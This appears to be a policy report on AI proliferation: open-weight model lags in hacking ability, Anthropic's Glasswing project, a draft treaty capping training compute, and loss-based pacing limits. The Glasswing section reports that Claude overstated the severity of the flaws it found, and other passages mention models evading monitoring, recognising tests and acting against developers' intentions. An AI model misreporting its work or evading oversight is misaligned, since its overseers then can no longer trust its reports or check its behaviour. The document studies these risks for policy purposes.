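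Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (turning them into working attacks), but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and they could already do a lot of that with models on general sale. The restriction therefore probably did more to hinder attackers than to help defenders.

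Anthropic excluded the public completely for nine weeks. On 9 June, according to mythos.one, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards in some areas. From then on, Anthropic relied on filters and on vetting its customers.

Both measures work only if a company controls the servers that run the model. Once a developer publishes weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and published the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

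### Measuring the lag in general ability

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a developer publishes a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which compares models over time.

By this method DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. K3.1 Pro had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

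These are lags on the day of release, and they grow until a better open-weight model appears. Fable 5.1's level became downloadable after 64 days, with the release of K3.1 Pro. On 3 December K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models and its score still matched that of Fable 5.1, so the best downloadable level was by then 93 days old.

The method also measures the lag from the date a closed model goes on general sale, so it understates the lag when a company has kept an equally capable model off the market. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Ergo's 175 days run from the release of Fable 5, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, nine weeks earlier. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, Ergo was nearly eight months behind the first model at that level.

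Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used a different measure and estimated the lag at 4.4 months. It fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy. But Epoch AI, which doesn't campaign for open models, estimated four months.

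In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks. They argue that people design each benchmark to separate the models of its time, and developers then improve their models' scores until nearly every model does well. On a 2023 test of school mathematics, an open-weight model released today might tie with the best closed one, so the measured lag would be zero. The same two models could be far apart at running a long software project, which the test doesn't cover.

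They instead divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and choose benchmarks for each. In every era, one leading company jumps ahead with a new method, and others work out what it did and close the gap. They find that open-weight models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before.

The objection is a good one, but the halving trend is based on three points, and the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the researchers' taste. The trend also measures the time to match the first model of an era, by which point the leader has usually released better ones. Raschka's figures don't show a steady halving, since the lag rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 days for R1. That fits the idea of cycles, because R1 was catching up with an entirely new method.

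### Hacking ability follows its own schedule

When Kimi K3 came out, its general scores caused alarm. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's ranking and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China's lag, previously six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks".

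The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability within days, and the results were much less alarming. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asks it to build attacks that exploit them. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 for none.

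The institutes also tested K3 on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into step by step without help. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which matters for misuse but doesn't show in its average. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, someone who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts against a real company might reveal the attacker, a risk the range leaves out because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

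AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before K3's weights were released, also measured the lag in hacking directly, using 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges. The best open-weight model at the time, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

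The longer lag on ranges suggests that short tests overstate the capabilities of open-weight models, although AISI considers its evidence from ranges weaker because it has fewer ranges than short tests. The cause of a stalled attack is also unclear, since the model may have lacked the knowledge to get past a particular defence or may have failed to keep track of a long plan.

Then K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap in about three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, up from K3's 44, and 64% on its Cyber Index, up from 41%. On one hacking test, CyberGym-E2E, K3.1 Pro reached 95%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

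AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the two models were about equally good on three new ranges with stronger defences, and that neither completed the hardest. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published on 4 November, 148 days after Mythos 5's release on 9 June. That lag is more than twice the 64 days that the general index shows for the same model.

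| Open-weight model | What the researchers compared | Source | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | General index | Raschka | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General index | Raschka | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | General index | Raschka | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Raschka | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | General index | Raschka | 175 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
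| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | About 5 months |

A model a few months behind the leader is much less capable at hacking. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind about 36%.

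### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's own choices explain some of the difference. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that as Moonshot increased post-training, its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws, which the company had not intended. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept ordinary coding tasks.

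Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test. The model receives source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to find a way to run its own code. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) puts K3 at 33%.

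The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest seems to come from general programming ability, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the removed skills back in. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but only the company can run this test. Maier is also right that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

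### What shortens and lengthens the lag

The lag should depend partly on how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls. In the previous section's example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips lagged by nine months, or by about four if distillation cut the gap to threefold. The general lags in the table are two to six months, so falling compute requirements alone would explain them only if the compute gap were much smaller than tenfold. The gap may well be smaller for any single training run, since Anthropic's runs have typically taken less compute than outsiders estimated.

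Published methods also help followers, as DeepSeek's recipe for R1 did. A follower can now improve a model substantially through reinforcement learning, without building a new base model. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, went from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming work. It is unclear from this case how much Moonshot copied and how much it worked out itself.

Secrecy can lengthen the lag, though it protected o1 for only about four months. Blocking certain answers might slow the spread of a particular skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than it was overall. A model trained on Fable 5's answers would learn little about attacks from them, because Anthropic diverts the riskiest requests to a weaker model. If that is what happened, the protection was brief, since K3.1 Pro made up much of the difference by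 October.

Keeping a model private, as Anthropic does with its strongest one, should work better because rivals need to query a model to distil from it. They can still catch up by other means, and a developer can't make money from its lead without selling access to the model.

Open-weight developers can also choose to wait. Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push the limit of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every capable developer followed this as a rule, it would guarantee defenders at least three months. A single developer that didn't follow it would end the wait, as a single replica did for GPT-2.

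### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". This is much the same interval as Heim and Pilz's "critical period". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments trying to keep a fixed level of capability from criminals would have to monitor more people and machines every year.

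She compares this with a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on access would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

Toner therefore wants governments to use the delay to prepare. For hacking, this could mean helping power and water companies improve their security, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She supports modest restrictions that lengthen the delay, and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, which let preparation start sooner.

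She concedes that the buffer may be too short for the work, particularly if several dangers arrive at once. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no warning.

The buffer for Mythos was about seven months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. This assumes Mythos Preview was roughly as good as Mythos 5. The buffer was shorter for less reliable attacks, because K3 could already occasionally complete a full simulated attack in July.

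### What Glasswing did with the time

Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The security company Palo Alto Networks included five times as many patches as usual in one release. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

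By contrast, when Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, far fewer flaws reached each successive stage between discovery and repair.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
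| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports were sent without anyone checking them first, because some maintainers asked for them directly. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic had already concluded that the limiting factor was now the time people had to check, report and repair flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier dismisses the project as "a fantastic PR move", complains that almost nothing had been patched, and objects that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Some of this criticism was premature, because in May developers were still within the usual 90 days they get before a flaw becomes public.

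Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. By September, only about a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

Measuring fixes against all 26,153 findings makes the result look worse than it was, because many findings were minor or would have turned out to be mistakes. Claude also exaggerated how serious they were. Where the ledger had both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. It is fairer to measure fixes against the roughly 2,500 findings that maintainers had received. They had fixed 8% of those by the ledger's count, or 17% by the dashboard's.

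Maintainers were patching too slowly to fix the reported flaws within the buffer. The Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 confirmed patches by 22 May, so the dashboard's total of 421 means that fewer than 100 were added a month over the summer. About 2,000 reported flaws were still open. At that rate, fixing them would take more than a year and a half, even if Anthropic reported no more, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out two months later. Even a patched flaw can still be exploited on systems where the patch hasn't been installed.

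Glasswing therefore seems to have given a useful head start to large companies with their own security staff, but left open-source projects with a long list of problems. Much of the companies' work didn't require the restricted model. In three weeks, business customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. For the next buffer, paying people who can check and repair open-source software would probably help more than giving earlier access to a better model. At the launch, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with $100 million in credits for finding flaws.

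### From downloadable to cheap to run

Some people can't afford to run a large model even when its weights are public. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips at $3 an hour each costs $54 an hour. A criminal group can afford this, though a teenager probably can't for long.

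Smaller open-weight models are already much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but someone could make 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on consumer hardware. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected scores for over 5,000 open models on six benchmarks. The number of parameters a model needed to average 35% across the benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year.

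Puri then estimated the computing power needed to repeat real campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. He broke each campaign into pieces of text, sound and pictures, and measured the computation for each piece on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. He varied the assumptions many times. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were more than enough for every campaign, even at the upper estimates.

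This shows that computing power is no obstacle to such campaigns, but, as Puri acknowledges, it doesn't show that small models are good enough to make them succeed. Some of the evidence he cites suggests they might be, including an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than people. Such campaigns also involve much easier tasks than breaking into a defended network.

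Lowering compute limits far enough to stop such campaigns would do a lot of damage, because it would block ordinary work first. Puri measured examples of such work, including predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and all of them needed more computation than the harmful campaigns did.

If the tenfold yearly reduction in size also held for hacking, the size of model needed to match K3.1 Pro would fall from about 3 trillion parameters to 30 billion in two years, and such a model would run on a good gaming computer around the end of 2028. Toner similarly gives a couple of years for a capability to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip. The 2028 estimate is very rough, because Puri's trend comes from much weaker models on easier tests, and a small model may never hold all the detailed knowledge of a large one. Owners of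 old and rarely updated systems can still use it as a date to plan for, though professionals will have been using the large model since well before then.

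## A proposed international cap on training compute

Controls on who may use a model stop working once somebody publishes its weights. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI, want governments to stop anyone from training much stronger models in the first place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge of the ban. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

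### What the treaty would limit

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Illegal |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Illegal |
| Either kind of training | From 10^22 operations up to those limits | Inspectors must approve it in advance |
| Either kind of training | Below 10^22 operations | No duties |
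| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Faster than 16 H100s | Only in a registered and monitored facility, within 120 days |

The cap of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would ban larger training runs, while those thresholds only trigger duties. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

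Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the ones with public weights, so the treaty would limit how much further anyone may train them. By a very rough estimate from GPU-hours, the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the limit on further training. The final training of R1 took about 5 × 10^22, so it would have been legal with approval.

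To get approval, a developer would have to show an international technical body its training code and data. Inspectors at the data centre from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

The limit on clusters supports the cap because the owner of an unregistered cluster would need two years to reach the cap. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24 when running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. Faster chips don't loosen the limit, because the treaty measures clusters by speed, but more people will be able to afford a cluster that fast as prices fall.

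Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### How efficiency gains undo the cap

Better algorithms would undo the treaty in two ways, which Barnett, who also worked on the draft, describes in *The Closing Window*. Developers could first train a dangerous model legally under the cap, and later do so on clusters too small to need registration.

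The next table shows how soon each failure would happen, from the slowest to the fastest rate that Barnett cites, if a dangerous model took an illustrative 10^26 operations today. Sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute required | Time until the model fits under the cap | Time until 16 H100s can train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
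| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

The failures come only months apart because Scher and colleagues matched the cluster limit to the cap. If governments lowered only the cap, they would make the training illegal again but would soon be unable to detect it, so they would have to lower both limits together.

The cap also becomes less effective while governments negotiate. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, 10^24 operations in late 2026 produce as much capability as 6 × 10^24 did when Scher and colleagues published their draft. DeepSeek used less than that for R1, so a cap meant to rule out models of R1's quality would now allow them.

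### A falling cap and wider monitoring

Some proposals include a way to lower their limits. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency reduce the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the cap or the cluster limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This is much faster than amending California's law, but either country could block a lasting change.

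Lower limits would affect many more people. If the cluster limit fell as fast as the compute needed for a dangerous model, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years at the threefold rate, or about a year and a half at the sixfold rate. One H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, so even a university laboratory with a single H100 machine would have to register it. Soon afterwards the limit would reach ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could.

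Some training runs that companies could legally do one year would be illegal the next. Inspectors would also need access to more training data, which can include health records, bank data and trade secrets. The treaty would forbid inspectors to take data away, but each additional site they inspected would add to the risk of leaks.

The draft allows exemptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which could protect some harmless work. But Puri's measurements suggest that a very low cap would cover a lot of normal science, so it would need many exemptions.

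### Restrictions on research

The other option is to slow the efficiency gains themselves. The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training outside monitored facilities, and into faster or cheaper AI chips. An international office would tell governments which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

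Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary. They worry about steady progress, and also that a sudden breakthrough like the transformer might come with little warning for governments. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would be useless.

Slowing research would extend the cap's life much more than lowering the cap would. In the example above, the cap lasts 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Lowering the cap tenfold would add 1.3 years. If restrictions on research instead reduced the yearly rate from sixfold to twofold, the original cap would last 6.6 years. Such restrictions could therefore help a lot even if many researchers ignored them, as long as they slowed progress overall.

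The proposal would do serious harm to science. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI, which seems optimistic, because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a language model may do the same for a medical model. Officials would have to judge methods by how others might use them. The ban on better chips would affect an industry with about a million employees, and everyone who buys computing power would lose the benefit of falling prices.

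Researchers would lose some privacy too. Governments could keep track of where they work, American and Chinese officials could interview them, and some organisations would have auditors on site. How many people this affected would depend on how broadly officials defined the group to be monitored. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

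Such limits have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and in 1975 biologists voluntarily gave up some experiments with recombinant DNA. Scher and colleagues admit that these precedents show only that governments can adopt such rules, and that AI research may be harder to control because small projects need little more than a few people and ordinary computers.

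Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he expects these to be hard to enforce. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its classified programmes cannot prove that it has no secret AI project. He considers the effects of continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which makes sense because a published method cannot be made secret again.

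Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI could do the research. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, partly because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption now looks weak. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. A treaty signed now would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

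### The argument after Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which reopened the question of how long a pause could last. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called Anthropic's statement "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute.

The post was mainly about Plan A, a proposal that takes the opposite approach to research from the draft treaty. It would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN feared that smaller, unmonitored clusters would soon be enough, or already were. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed and that the pause would have to be shorter. The disclosure suggested that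 frontier models take less compute than outsiders had thought and that algorithmic advances are easier to find.

Vladimir Nesov's new guess for the compute used for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is a quarter of his old one. If a dangerous model also needs only a quarter of the compute that planners assumed, a cap on training compute lasts 15 months less than planned at the threefold rate and nine months less at the sixfold rate. If algorithms are also improving faster than planners assumed, the cap would last even less time.

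Nesov replied that the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He supposes that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. He expects the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

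If Nesov's guesses are about right, unregistered clusters are far from dangerous under the draft treaty. Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and doing it in one year would take about 3,200. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips but are unsure about those with 1,000. The problem would be much more urgent under a plan that left clusters of a few thousand chips unmonitored.

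But Nesov's reply concerns only the compute needed today. At the sixfold rate, the number of chips needed would fall from 3,200 to about 530 in one year and 90 in two, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. So 2001zhaozhao is still right that a pause would have to be shorter, even if the danger is not immediate.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

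A limit on what models can do would not weaken in this way. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. The companies would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's tools that check a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics came at 0.76. At the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months, so companies would have to agree quickly.

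A log-perplexity limit of 0.70 would apply to any model that reached 0.70, whether its training took 10^27 operations or 10^24. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a commentator called Tenobrus, who considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.72. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. For instance, dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage would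 give both models the same score.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using loss alone as a limit, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises his three reasons.

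A limit on loss could stop a less capable model before a more capable one, because loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models, and with almost no downside. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do this deliberately, but considers loss harder to game than most other plausible measures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise prefer a concrete number to a rule that only requires companies to argue convincingly that a model is safe. They support a loss limit but think other ways of pacing AI would work better.

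Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is strong because a rule meant to make AI safer could encourage riskier training.

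Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These added measures would reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, and they are closer to the dangers that a pause is supposed to prevent. They would also make manipulating any one number less useful.

### What limits on ability leave open

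| Limit on | Does cheaper pretraining weaken it? | When the result is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Before training | Says little about the method or later training |
| Pretraining loss | No | During pretraining | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability after training | No | After training | Depends on having a test for the dangerous skill |
| Ability to avoid monitoring | No | After training | Models may recognise the test |
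| AI's effect on AI research | No | After researchers have used the model | Depends on the company's own records |

A loss limit accounts only for gains in pretraining efficiency. Post-training methods also keep improving, so the most capable model a company can build at a fixed loss gets better each year, as Ivanov found for open-weight models. The limit would therefore need to become stricter over time, as a compute cap would.

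Kaplan's capability measures don't have that problem, but most of them come too late for the draft treaty, which aims to stop dangerous models from existing. Companies could test a model at intervals during training and stop early. That would help with gradual improvements, but they would need to know which abilities to test for. Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing or training them, which would make test results less reliable.

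Limits on models also leave companies free to improve their methods during a pause. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, warns that these improvements would accumulate and that the pause would probably end suddenly if China stole them. He prefers caps on compute and thinks it is crucial to limit AI research as well as the models that companies train.

A limit on ability also becomes harder to enforce as the compute needed to reach it falls, even if the limit stays the same. A few leading companies can agree to measure their models and share the results. Later, more developers will be able to reach the limit, including some that never signed the agreement. Inspectors can look for a large data centre, but they can't measure the loss or test the abilities of a model they don't know about.

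The most workable arrangement would probably use both kinds of limit, with capability tests for the companies that inspectors can already see and chip controls to find everyone else. The draft treaty goes some way towards this by having its technical body evaluate models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 operations, so that governments could lower the cap if those models were more capable than expected.

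## How to estimate the remaining useful life of a control

A control that relies on expensive compute can still be worth adopting if the people responsible for it know roughly when it will stop working and have a replacement ready. They can estimate that date in six steps:

1. Name the capability and the actor. "Hacking" is too broad, but "breaking into a defended company network, by a criminal group with $160,000" is specific enough.
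2. Find what the capability costs now, using the cheapest known method.
3. Find what the actor can obtain or, for a legal threshold, how much compute the law leaves unregulated. The cost divided by this amount is the margin.
4. Choose the yearly rate of decline that fits the control.
5. Divide the logarithm of the margin by the logarithm of that rate.
6. Shorten the result to allow for events that would end the control at once, such as the release or theft of a model's weights.

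### Finding the inputs

The current cost depends on what the actor can get for free. DeepSeek spent $294,000 adding R1's reasoning ability to V3, and about $5.9 million on the whole model, including V3. A team with $100,000 therefore faced a margin of 3 if it could download V3, and 59 if it had to train a base model itself.

An actor's resources are also easy to underestimate, because one actor can combine several sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines in several continents, and in one such project the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether training across several sites can keep up with the leading companies.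 Barnett warns that governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, so a control can also increase an actor's resources.

For a threshold set in operations, the right rate of decline includes only improvements in methods. For an actor with a limited budget, it also includes changes in hardware prices and growth in the budget. The control itself may slow the decline by limiting researchers' experiments, as Barnett notes, or by leaving followers with no better model to distil from.

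### A margin of 1,000

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations and an actor can manage 10^23. At the efficiency and rental price DeepSeek reported, these would cost about $160 million and $160,000. The next table shows how long this 1,000-fold margin would last at four rates of improvement in methods. The second-to-last column adds hardware that gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, as in *Meek Models*, and the last column also adds an assumed budget that doubles each year.

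| Yearly fall in compute required | Better methods only | With cheaper hardware | With cheaper hardware and a doubling budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

Hardware and budgets matter most if methods improve slowly. Together they cut the margin's life by almost half at the threefold rate but by only a fifth at the 60-fold rate.

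Budget growth is the least predictable of the three. A criminal group's budget may not grow at all, while a start-up can multiply its budget by ten in one funding round. At the threefold rate with cheaper hardware, a tenfold increase would immediately shorten the control's remaining life by more than a year and a half.

### From one rate to a range

Nobody knows the true rate, so a planner should use a range of rates instead of picking one. Suppose the planner's median estimate is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 3-fold and 33-fold. If the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, the chance that the control has expired after t years is

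P(T ≤ t) = 1 − Φ((ln(M)/t − μ) / σ)

Here M is the margin, μ is the logarithm of the median rate (2.30), σ is the spread of the curve (0.94), and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For a margin of 1,000, considering only better methods, a control's median remaining life is 3.0 years, with a 10% chance that it lasts less than 2.0 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 6.3. An error in the margin matters less than this uncertainty. If the capability needs only a quarter of the compute the planner assumed, the median falls by about seven months.

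The formula does not yet include sudden events. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody publishes or steals the weights of a model with the capability. This assumption is not extreme. If five developers have such a model and each has an independent 5% chance per year of releasing the weights or having them stolen, the chance of at least one release or theft in a given year is 23%.

| Time from now | Chance of expiry from better methods alone | Chance of expiry with a 20% yearly risk of release or theft |
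|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Under 1% | 20% |
| 2 years | 11% | 43% |
| 3 years | 50% | 74% |
| 4 years | 73% | 89% |

The risk of release or theft lowers the median life from 3.0 years to 2.2. It has a much larger effect on early failures, reducing the time until the chance of expiry reaches 10% from about two years to less than six months.

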